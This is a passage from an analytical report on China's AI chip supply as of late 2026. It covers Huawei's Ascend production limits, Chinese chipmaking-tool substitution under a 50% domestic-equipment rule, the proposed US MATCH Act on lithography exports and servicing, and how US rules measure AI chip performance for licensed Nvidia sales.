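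Huawei's price rises have also removed much of its price advantage. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, which gave Nvidia 3.4 times as much FP4 performance per dollar. At the roughly $37,000 Huawei quoted in September, Nvidia's lead grows to about 6.3 times. The two chips would have tied on bandwidth per dollar at $20,000, but at the higher price the B300 offers nearly twice as much.

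### Is production capacity the only serious problem?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that Chinese AI processors were only two years behind American ones and that their hardware and software were good enough. He said the one real problem was insufficient production, mainly at advanced nodes, and that it would last through 2028. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, acknowledged that the company's capacity did not meet demand even within China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. By December 2026, some customers who had ordered Huawei's Ascend 950DT in the previous two months faced delivery dates in the second half of 2027, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*.

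The evidence of a shortage is strong, but for Huawei's best processors it points more to memory than to SMIC's wafers. Huawei and three smaller Chinese companies raised their prices by 20% to 50% in 2026 as HBM became more expensive. In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reported that Huawei had told some customers to find their own HBM. Huawei would have little reason to do this if it lacked the logic dies to go with the memory. Patel and colleagues also note that when China sought relief from US controls in the 2025 trade talks, it asked for HBM and not for lithography machines or access to TSMC. Logic capacity is more likely to limit production of the 950PR, which may not need HBM, and of chips from the many other designers waiting for SMIC's lines.

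Others emphasize systems and software, which can get more work out of weaker processors. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical cables, while Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72 processors. At the same precision, the Huawei system delivers about 300 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) and the Nvidia rack about 180. The Huawei system draws nearly four times as much power, so it uses about 2.4 times as much electricity per operation. Huawei has installed more than 1,000 systems of this type, which would contain at least 384,000 processors if each had 384.

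Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 processors, with 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system. Data travelling between groups passes through shared links that can become congested, so the processors cannot all communicate with one another at full speed at once. This design suits "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text and can spread those parts over many processors. For other work, much of the performance depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring processors. Huawei has not published the bandwidth figures needed to judge the system as a whole.

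The software has improved. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. It then adapted V4 to Ascend before releasing the model in April 2026, and by December it was serving large numbers of users on Huawei's processors. DeepSeek reports that a 950DT achieves 30% to 40% of the performance of Nvidia's B200 when running a model. That is well above the 15% implied by the FP4 comparison with the similar B300, but below the 50% implied by memory bandwidth. DeepSeek had tuned its own model for the chip, and the result does not cover training.

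Better software raises the output of every Ascend already installed, and it is the most plausible way for Chinese companies to narrow the gap before 2028. Building larger clusters does less to relieve the shortage, because replacing each strong processor with several weak ones requires more dies, memory and electricity.

### What could change by 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to ease. It estimates that Nvidia had access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese memory makers could supply to Huawei, and projects that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from domestic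 suppliers, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would rise to 11% of Nvidia's.

SMIC has little room left to improve the logic dies with DUV machines. David Dai of Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese fabs "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could still reach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process with N+4, but it would probably have to use quadruple patterning on another important wiring layer. They expect the move to N+4 to take longer, cost more and leave less margin for error than the move to N+3.

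In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into the same area without shrinking them. The first phone chip to use it, the Kirin 9050, was in mass production by October 2026, and Huawei reports that its density rose by 53.5%. AI processors are harder to stack because their dies are larger and produce much more heat. In Epoch AI's example, half of all two-die stacks would work with phone-sized dies, but only about 1% would work with 800 mm² dies, not counting failures in joining the dies. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to introduce stacked processors made on a much denser process.

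## China's domestic-tool requirement and its toolmakers

China's goal of 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030 would require a great deal of new equipment, and foreign governments could block much of it. Beijing is therefore trying to build up Chinese toolmakers. In 2025 it began requiring chipmakers to use Chinese-made equipment for at least half of any new capacity, a rule that mostly affects mature-node fabs.

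### The 50% rule

Chipmakers in China need state approval to build or expand a plant. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had recently begun telling applicants to prove, through their procurement tenders, that at least half the equipment would be Chinese. Officials typically reject applications that fall short. Reuters revealed the rule on 30 December 2025, in a report carried by Daily Sabah as *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). Beijing has not published the rule, and the industry ministry did not respond to Reuters. One source said the authorities would like a share well above 50% and eventually want fabs to use only Chinese equipment.

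Officials relax the requirement for advanced lines because Chinese companies cannot yet supply all the tools. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* describes these exemptions as temporary and reports that regulators are strictest with mature-node lines. The rule therefore limits foreign toolmakers' sales in the part of the market that US controls left open. US law may still allow a foundry building a 28 nm line to buy American etching machines, but Beijing may refuse to let it build the line if it buys too many foreign tools.

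Reuters' sources did not specify whether "half" means half the machines or half the equipment spending. In 2025, Chinese tools made up about 23% of Chinese chipmakers' spending on new equipment but 35% of installed machines, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. If both figures describe the same machines, the average Chinese tool cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. At that price ratio, a fab with equal numbers of each would spend about 36% of its equipment budget on Chinese tools.

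The 35% figure is ambiguous. 이 describes it as the share of all machines already in Chinese fabs, up from 25% a year earlier. For that share to rise so fast, fabs would have had to expand their stock by 15% in one year and buy no foreign machines, unless they also scrapped many foreign ones. But foreign suppliers received 77% of the spending, so the figure more likely covers machines installed during 2025. That is also a natural reading of *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026).

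By December 2026 there were no reports of a new threshold. Beijing had added other incentives, including a subsidy of up to 15% for chipmakers that buy domestic tools, according to VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn*. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory, is aiming for 70% domestic tools but still depends on foreign ones for its advanced chips. A worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment also led more Chinese buyers to turn to local suppliers.

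### Why toolmakers need mature-node fabs

Faults in a new chipmaking tool often appear slowly. Residue builds up on the chamber walls, or a pump wears, and the thousandth wafer comes out slightly different from the first. Engineers find these faults by running the tool on production wafers for months and comparing the results with those of the machine it would replace. They would have to process about 30,000 wafers without seeing a fault to be 95% confident that it ruins fewer than one wafer in 10,000. At 50 wafers an hour, that takes 25 days of continuous running, and a redesign can mean starting again. A toolmaker can run blank wafers in its own laboratory, but only finished chips show whether the tool has harmed the yield.

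Mistakes cost less in a mature-node fab, because each wafer is worth far less than a wafer of AI processors. Older processes also tolerate larger errors. A 2 nm etching error is 5% of the width of a 40 nm line but 10% of the width of a 20 nm line, which is roughly the width SMIC needs in some layers of its 7 nm-class process.

Chinese toolmakers used to have trouble getting their machines into fabs. A fab that replaces a proven American machine with an untested Chinese one risks losing output, while much of the benefit goes to the toolmaker. A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters that before the 2023 US restrictions, SMIC and other fabs "would not really give Chinese firms a chance". Under the 50% rule, every fab that wants to expand has to take that risk.

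### Etching tools, from 28 nm to 7 nm

An etching machine turns a gas into plasma and drives the plasma's electrically charged particles down onto the wafer, where they remove the material that the stencil leaves exposed. The machine has to cut straight down, stop at the right layer and produce the same result at the wafer's edge as at its centre.

Naura supplies more than 60% of the furnaces that SMIC uses to grow and treat layers at 28 nm, according to CNews' *Китай резко ускорил импортозамещение «железа» для выпуска чипов* (2026). Chinese companies also supply over 40% of etching tools, and many of these probably work at 28 nm or above because most Chinese logic capacity is at mature nodes. Naura then brought its etching tools into use at 14 nm. By December 2025 it was testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line, two sources told Reuters. One of them said the 50% rule had forced Naura to improve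 quickly.

Testing at 7 nm is still an early stage. An advanced process has dozens of etching steps, and a tool that can do the easy ones may fail at the hardest. The status of the most advanced machine from AMEC, Naura's smaller rival, is less certain. CNews reports that AMEC's 5 nm etcher has supposedly passed tests at TSMC, but VietNamNet, relaying the same Chinese coverage, says only that validation has begun.

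Better Chinese etching tools would be especially useful for making AI processors, because multiple patterning adds many etching steps. If Naura's and AMEC's tools can handle these steps well, SMIC will depend less on Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, though it will still need lithography machines.

### Domestic share by type of tool

| Type of tool | Chinese share, around the end of 2025 | Chinese suppliers include |
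|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and removal of light-sensitive coating | About 50% | Naura, ACM Research |
| Etching | Over 40% | Naura, AMEC |
| Deposition | Over 40% | Naura, Piotech |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% | – |
| Lithography | 18% | SMEE |

The cleaning figure in the top row is an analysts' estimate of self-sufficiency reported by Daily Sabah. The other figures are shares of tools reported by CNews, so they are not strictly comparable with it. The share for inspection has risen by 10 percentage points since 2022 and the share for lithography by 6. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of sales of all types of tools in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times, which is consistent with the 23% of spending in 2025.

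Fabs are replacing the easier tools first. If officials count machines, a fab can meet the 50% rule without buying any Chinese lithography machines. It can also fill much of the quota at one stage of production, as YMTC did when it raised Piotech's share of one type of deposition tool from 15% to 30%.

Chinese toolmakers' sales are growing quickly. In the first half of 2025, Naura's revenue rose 30% to 16 billion yuan and AMEC's rose 44% to 5 billion yuan. A year later, most of the eight main toolmakers were still growing, at rates between 14% and 69%.

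### Lithography machines in use and in testing

The 18% share for lithography probably consists almost entirely of "dry" machines, which have no water between the lens and the wafer. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, makes dry machines that use light of 365 or 248 nm. These machines cannot print the finest layers of a 28 nm chip, but even advanced chips have coarser layers that they can print.

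SMEE's machines are in production use, although the performance figures come from the company. In November 2026 it said the machines had processed more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese chipmakers and were operational over 92% of the time, according to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. A machine that exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs 92% of the time handles about 800,000 a year. Twelve or thirteen machines could reach 10 million in one year, so the total is believable but is not evidence of a large fleet. SMEE says its imaging is comparable to that of foreign machines, but acknowledges that its machines are still slower and align layers less accurately.

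Immersion machines are much harder to build. SMEE reportedly introduced one for 28 nm in 2023, but Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* found no evidence that any chipmaker had adopted it for mass production. Procurement records don't show a breakthrough either. State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, but the orders averaged only about $290,000, so most were probably for parts.

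The evidence is better for a machine from Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company founded in August 2023. In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion machines. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna, citing one unnamed source, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Aishengna had taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a lithography startup affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered the first five by the end of July, and that fabs were testing whether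 the machines could make 28 nm chips.

Five machines is a small output to describe as "mass production." ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. If Aishengna meets its targets, its 25 machines by the end of 2027 will equal about 7% of the 340 or more DUV machines already in Chinese fabs.

Even so, a small number of good machines could support a lot of AI chip production. If 20 machines each exposed 100 wafers an hour for 80% of the time, and a 7 nm-class wafer needed 35 immersion exposures, they could together handle about 33,000 wafers a month. That is slightly more than the Wall Street Journal's estimate of China's entire advanced capacity in 2025. The main obstacle is quality. The Reuters source said that Aishengna's machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan's analysts stressed alignment, speed, yield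 and reliability "over thousands of wafer runs".

The machine also uses some critical parts from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers are holding back production in 2026. SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine since September 2025, and approval of the new machines for mass production could take many more months.

Forecasts therefore differ on when China will produce immersion machines on a commercial scale. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected this in the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), which reports that forecast, presents the July news as a rebuke to it, but five machines under test do not refute it. François-Xavier Bouvignies of UBS, who thinks Chinese lithography is roughly where ASML was in 2004, estimates that mass production and use in fabs will take two to five years. If Aishengna delivers 20 machines in 2027 and chipmakers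 use them for production, the mid-2030s forecast will look far too slow.

Much less is known about Chinese EUV. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had built a prototype. Reuters later described the machine as years from production. EUV machines must work in a vacuum and use mirrors to focus the light, because air and glass absorb EUV light. A prototype may get some of this working but still be too slow or unreliable for a fab. China's output of AI processors in the next few years will therefore depend on DUV machines.

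### Did export controls speed up substitution?

In September 2026 several outlets reported apparent evidence that US export controls had helped Chinese suppliers. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* is based on Morgan Stanley's analysis of 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five companies that listed in 2026 worked on technologies for which China depends on other countries, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely tied to the chip supply chain.

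The mix of companies reaching the stock market changed, but the numbers do not establish why. The count starts in 2022, the year of the main US controls, so it includes no earlier trend for comparison. Beijing created the Star Market to finance strategic technologies, and a change in the government's priorities could also have had this effect.

Economists try to isolate the effect of controls with a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how much affected companies changed after a restriction and subtracts the change at similar companies that escaped it. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, applies this method to a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses. The US government initially targeted 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review, and those 18 served as the comparison. Chinese companies affected by the rule increased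 their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. The design is careful, but the rule is almost two decades old and covered a wide range of goods, and more patents don't necessarily lead to machines that work in a fab.

Studies of the Entity List's effect on innovation by Chinese companies have produced conflicting results. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* compared listed and unlisted Chinese manufacturers and found that research spending relative to company size rose by 16.58% in the year after listing, partly because the government gave listed companies more subsidies. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which used data on Chinese stock-market companies from 2017 to 2022, also found increases in research and patents. However, *Technological Decoupling?*, by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that listing reduced both the number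 and quality of a company's patents, based on an international patent database and taking citations into account. It also found losses among Chinese companies that had worked with American partners.

These results could all be correct. A company may spend more on research because it has lost access to foreign parts and knowledge, and get less for the money. Subsidies also raise patent counts more easily than patent quality.

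Naura and AMEC sell to sanctioned fabs such as SMIC, so the most relevant evidence for toolmakers is on how sanctions affect a company's suppliers. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* that Chinese suppliers' shares rose when the United States restricted exports to their customers. Those suppliers' research, patenting and profits then increased, while American suppliers' profits fell. These results are consistent with export controls giving domestic suppliers a protected market.

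Others argue that China would have replaced foreign tools even without export controls. China set up its chip fund in 2014 and announced Made in China 2025 a year later, long before the 2022 controls. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that substitution was unstoppable whether Washington tightened or eased its rules. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* cites the fund's growth as evidence that the controls backfired, but the fund had raised two of its three rounds by 2019.

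Chinese patents also increasingly draw on Chinese research. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) linked Chinese patents to the scientific papers behind them. China's share of that research rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, and passed the American share in 2021. These figures cover all technologies, so they show growing capability in general but do little to explain why fabs changed suppliers.

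The timing of tool sales suggests that export controls made a difference. Chinese toolmakers still had less than a tenth of their home market seven years after the fund began, and they gained most of their present share in the next five years. The connection is direct in at least one case. After the 2023 restrictions stopped Lam Research from servicing some of its machines in China, Naura developed replacements for their worn electrostatic chucks, which hold wafers in place.

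Controls also held toolmakers back. The United States put Naura on the Entity List in December 2024. Naura expected no material effect on its business, but an analyst cited in Caixin Global's *Chinese chip firms play down impact of new US export curbs* (2024) expected the new restrictions to slow Chinese toolmakers' research by forcing them to develop parts in China that they had bought abroad. The same problem now affects Aishengna, whose Chinese suppliers are running late.

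Controls therefore probably sped up the adoption of Chinese tools while making the most advanced ones harder to develop. They do not explain all of the increase. US restrictions are tightest on advanced lines, but Chinese fabs are also replacing foreign tools extensively at mature nodes, where many remain legal to buy. Fear of future restrictions, lower prices and the 50% rule are more likely explanations there than lost access to foreign machines. The rule may be partly a response to the controls, but it also serves an aim Beijing had pursued for a decade.

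The toolmakers' progress could greatly affect China's AI compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. Assuming tight US controls on AI processors, smuggling and rented computing, it projects a 17-fold American lead in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly and a fivefold lead if it grows quickly. Until Aishengna can supply reliable machines in quantity, rapid growth will depend on immersion machines from ASML.

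## The MATCH Act: a proposed ban on immersion lithography sales and servicing

ASML can still sell some immersion machines to Chinese fabs that make older chips, and its engineers can maintain many of those already installed. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would end these sales and require a licence for much of the servicing. As of 5 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it had not become law.

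### What the bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would ban certain tools and separately restrict certain companies. Officials would refuse licences to export any DUV immersion machine to anywhere in China, whatever the buyer planned to make. The ban would also cover some etching and deposition tools. Officials could add other tools if Chinese companies could not meet 75% of demand with machines that foreign chipmakers would choose as readily as the market leader's. Existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run, such as TSMC's in Nanjing, would be exempt.

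The company restrictions cover every Chinese toolmaker and every plant belonging to SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC. They apply to almost any equipment or part with American content, or with a chip made using American technology. An SMIC line making 180 nm power chips would therefore lose access to most foreign tools, even though it doesn't need immersion machines. The Senate text also covers any company that has a joint venture or research agreement with one of the five named companies. That could include new fab companies like SwaySure, which had already bought much of its equipment when BIS listed it.

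Allied governments would have a fixed period to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US rules to their companies. The foreign direct product rule can already cover most chipmaking tools, but BIS generally exempts exports from 33 countries. The department could apply US rules by removing that exemption or by restricting American components. ASML's light sources come from its Californian subsidiary Cymer, which gives Washington practical as well as legal leverage.

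### House and Senate versions

The House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a revised text in committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Chipmakers covered at every plant | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
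| Licences for new tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | Policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

The House and Senate versions of the MATCH Act differ in how they treat Hua Hong, which mostly makes mature-node chips, including power chips for AI servers. The House text would restrict only its plants that make advanced-node chips, while the Senate text would restrict all its plants. Such differences could matter a great deal, though ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the two versions identical in substance.

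The House text is also ambiguous about servicing. It states no presumption of denial for servicing applications, but requires officials to certify that they review them "under the same standard". That phrase could refer to the presumption of denial in the preceding clause, or mean only that American and allied standards match.

### From April to the defence bill

Baumgartner introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026. Two weeks later its sponsors circulated a draft that dropped a country-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools and eased the limits on servicing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, as AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records.

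The defence bill offered the MATCH Act a faster route into law because Congress passes one every year. The House approved its version in July while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). On 12 November three House committee chairmen called for the final bill to include the MATCH Act (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026).

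On 4 December, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the MATCH Act in the defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. As of 5 December, negotiators had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. The White House could still seek changes. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove a measure on AI chips from that year's defence bill.

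Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little, except that toolmakers would now need US permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. The negotiated version resembles the House text on that point. It is unclear from her report whether that version names Hua Hong and Huawei or expires after five years.

### The case for the bill

Supporters argue that controls based on a buyer's declared use are too easy to evade. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a House committee that immersion machines sold for older chips are "either stockpiled or diverted to more advanced production lines". Yet the House Select Committee on the CCP documented no such diversion. A country-wide ban would not require proof of diversion, because officials would no longer have to monitor how each fab used its machines.

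Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, estimates in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) calculates that the machines bought in 2024 alone could support production of several million 7 nm-class wafers a year.

That estimate assumes the machines run nonstop at 275 wafers an hour. If they ran at 100 wafers an hour for 80% of the time, with 35 immersion exposures per wafer, 90 machines could still process 1.8 million wafers a year, five times China's estimated advanced output in 2025. The calculation supports the claim that older machines could supply a large AI chip industry, but it also implies that China already owns far more lithography capacity than it uses for AI.

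Lithography machines are also the tools China is furthest from replacing. ASML ships 90% of the world's immersion machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Brown doesn't expect China to be able to make good enough machines in large numbers until the 2030s. The main challenge to that forecast is Aishengna's target of 20 machines in 2027.

Installed machines need regular servicing. ChinaTalk describes ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers working full-time inside fabs, calibrating tools, replacing parts and doing preventive maintenance. Some experts it cites think advanced tools would stop working within a year without this help. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts the time before yields deteriorate at 12 to 18 months.

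Supporters also consider it unfair that ASML and Tokyo Electron can keep servicing advanced Chinese fabs when American toolmakers need a licence. Those fabs have kept running without most American servicing, which suggests that predictions that a servicing ban would quickly shut them down are exaggerated. Losing lithography servicing would be harder to cope with, however, because Chinese companies have much less experience with lithography than with etching or deposition.

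A law would also be harder to reverse than a BIS rule, which any administration can relax. The House version's five-year limit would weaken this advantage, because the controls could expire around the time Brown expects Chinese immersion machines to become a serious alternative.

### What it could cost chip buyers and toolmakers

Hindustan Times argues that the bill would stop China from expanding production of 28 nm chips and would restrict supplies of older memory. Chinese foundries are building most of the world's new 12-inch mature-node capacity, and a new 28 nm line needs immersion machines to operate.

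Most power-management chips use processes of 90 nm or larger, so the company restrictions threaten their supply more than the lithography ban does. Restrictions on CXMT could also prolong the global shortage of ordinary DRAM, which AI servers outside China also need.

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. With forecast revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion, that is about €9 billion. Analysts expect the bill to remove only part of it:

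- JPMorgan estimates that ASML's revenue could be 10% lower than projected and its earnings per share about 12% lower, according to Pascoe (2026), in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*. In the worst case, ASML could lose half its revenue from servicing immersion machines.
- Bernstein's David Dai puts 16% of revenue at risk from a complete ban on immersion exports to China, according to *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik*, an article for German investors. He does not present this as a forecast of the immediate loss.

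ASML could probably recover some of those sales elsewhere. It expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, and *ASML Aktie*, from the same investor site, notes that other customers might take the delivery slots that Chinese buyers lost. Losing the Chinese sales would threaten ASML's research budget more after the AI boom, when the company might have no waiting list.

The three large American toolmakers earned $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The bill threatens their sales there mainly through its company restrictions, which would cover SMIC's and CXMT's older production lines as well as their advanced ones.

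### Who would maintain the machines

Opponents also fear that a servicing ban would give Chinese companies the need and the opportunity to learn how ASML's machines work. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist, told Hindustan Times that Aishengna would probably take over maintenance of the machines, and that it could hire ASML's local engineers, take the machines apart and study their data. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would help Chinese competitors develop faster, though ASML has an obvious interest in opposing the restrictions.

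A Chinese fab can already take apart a machine it owns, but it would risk losing ASML's support and a very expensive production tool. Under a complete servicing ban, it would have no ASML support to lose. Many of ASML's service engineers in China are Chinese, according to ChinaTalk, and could keep servicing the machines for another employer.

Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. An immersion machine's laser wears out, and the replacement normally comes from Cymer or its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute, but ChinaTalk thinks nobody knows how well the fabs would manage. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, argues in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) that continued sales don't protect ASML, because Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out.

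### Dutch and European opposition

The Dutch government objects to the controls and to Washington's claim that it can impose them. In November it called the bill's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and might leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He also objected that Washington still allowed some advanced AI chips to be sold there.

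Sjoerdsma is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passes, he plans to consider European countermeasures and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on one another, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. He added that European controls do not leak. ASML sold most of the disputed machines legally, so his claim is hard to reconcile with the concern behind the bill unless "leak" means only illegal exports.

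The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 meeting on 14 and 15 December. European cooperation matters to the bill's success because Dutch licensing officials and ASML know far more than BIS about where the machines are and how fabs use them. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures.

### Effect on AI compute in the first year

Losing access to new machines would barely affect China's AI output in the first year. If the bill became law in late December 2026 with the House deadline, allies would have until August 2027 to act, or October with an extension. At the 2024–25 rate, Chinese fabs could import about 60 more immersion machines before August. They might order more ahead of the ban, although ASML has little spare capacity.

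SMIC usually takes 16 months to bring a line into use. A line for which it could not buy machines in October 2027 would otherwise have begun supplying customers around February 2029, and any AI processors from that line would have come several months later.

Losing servicing could reduce output sooner, but probably not before the second half of 2028 if the 12-to-18-month estimate is right. Fabs could also stock up on parts before the rules took effect.

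Huawei's supply of logic chips would be well protected even then. Suppose poor maintenance halved both China's advanced output, from 360,000 to 180,000 wafers a year, and the yield, from 40% to 20%. At that yield, the 750,000 Ascend 950s planned for 2026 would need about 52,000 wafers. SMIC could make them by cutting production of phone chips. Damage to CXMT's lines would reduce AI output more directly, because high-bandwidth memory already limits production of the Ascend 950DT.

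### Effect after five years

The ban on new machines would have a larger effect each year. Brown calculates that if China imported no more machines, it could make only about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035, even if it used every machine for AI. If imports continued at the 2024–25 rate, China might come close to matching American production within ten years, but only if it prioritized AI and American growth slowed. Both results assume that China learns to make the other tools it needs, so that only lithography limits its production.

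A simple calculation shows how the ban on new machines and the loss of servicing would interact. It starts with the roughly 340 machines now in Chinese fabs and assumes that mature-node chips and ordinary memory need 200 of them.

| Situation over five years | Machines working at the end | Left for advanced chips and HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of 90 a year, full servicing | 790 | 590 |
| No imports, machines kept running | 340 | 140 |
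| No imports, 20 usable Chinese machines a year | 440 | 240 |
| No imports, 10% of machines lost each year | 201 | About 0 |

The figure of 200 is illustrative, and it would rise if production of older chips kept growing. But the calculation shows why a ban could affect AI more than would be expected from the total number of machines. In the last case, Beijing would have to divert machines from car chips or ordinary memory to keep making AI processors.

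The drop in AI output would depend mainly on what else is scarce. At 80% availability and 100 to 275 wafers an hour, 140 machines could handle roughly 230,000 to 640,000 wafers a month at the 7 nm class, many times the 30,000 estimated for 2025. If Chinese companies still had poor yields and too little HBM in 2031, they could not use all that capacity, and a ban on new machines would have little effect on their output. If they had solved those problems, the ban could become the main limit on their output.

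The outright ban has apparently been dropped, so the effect of the servicing rules depends on how officials use their discretion. In the past BIS has been strict with ASML's repair-related applications but more generous with American equipment for SMIC. If BIS approves most servicing, the existing machines will keep running. If it refuses, the largest losses would probably come in the second and third years, before Chinese engineers and parts suppliers could catch up.

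The bill could let foundries and memory makers outside China get some machines sooner, which would help the supply of AI computing power. The loss of new Chinese mature-node capacity would begin to matter around early 2029, after SMIC expects the current shortage to end. Supplies of ordinary DRAM could tighten sooner if CXMT lost access to parts and servicing for its existing lines.

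## Nvidia's H20 and H200: licensed sales of AI chips to China

Chinese companies that cannot get enough Ascends would like to buy from Nvidia, which held 66% of China's AI processor market in 2024, according to Bernstein. The US government decides which chips Nvidia may sell in China. Since 2025 the Chinese government has also limited what its companies may buy, and in 2026 only a small part of what the US government was willing to license reached China.

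### How US rules measure an AI chip

In October 2023 BIS adopted a measure called total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the legal definition, which amounts to:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its theoretical peak speed by the bit length of the operation, using whichever number format gives the highest result. It does not count the extra speed from skipping zeros in the data. Nvidia's specifications for the H200 list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with zero-skipping, twice its ordinary speed of 1,979 trillion. The H200's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, the same as the older H100's. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion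 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368.

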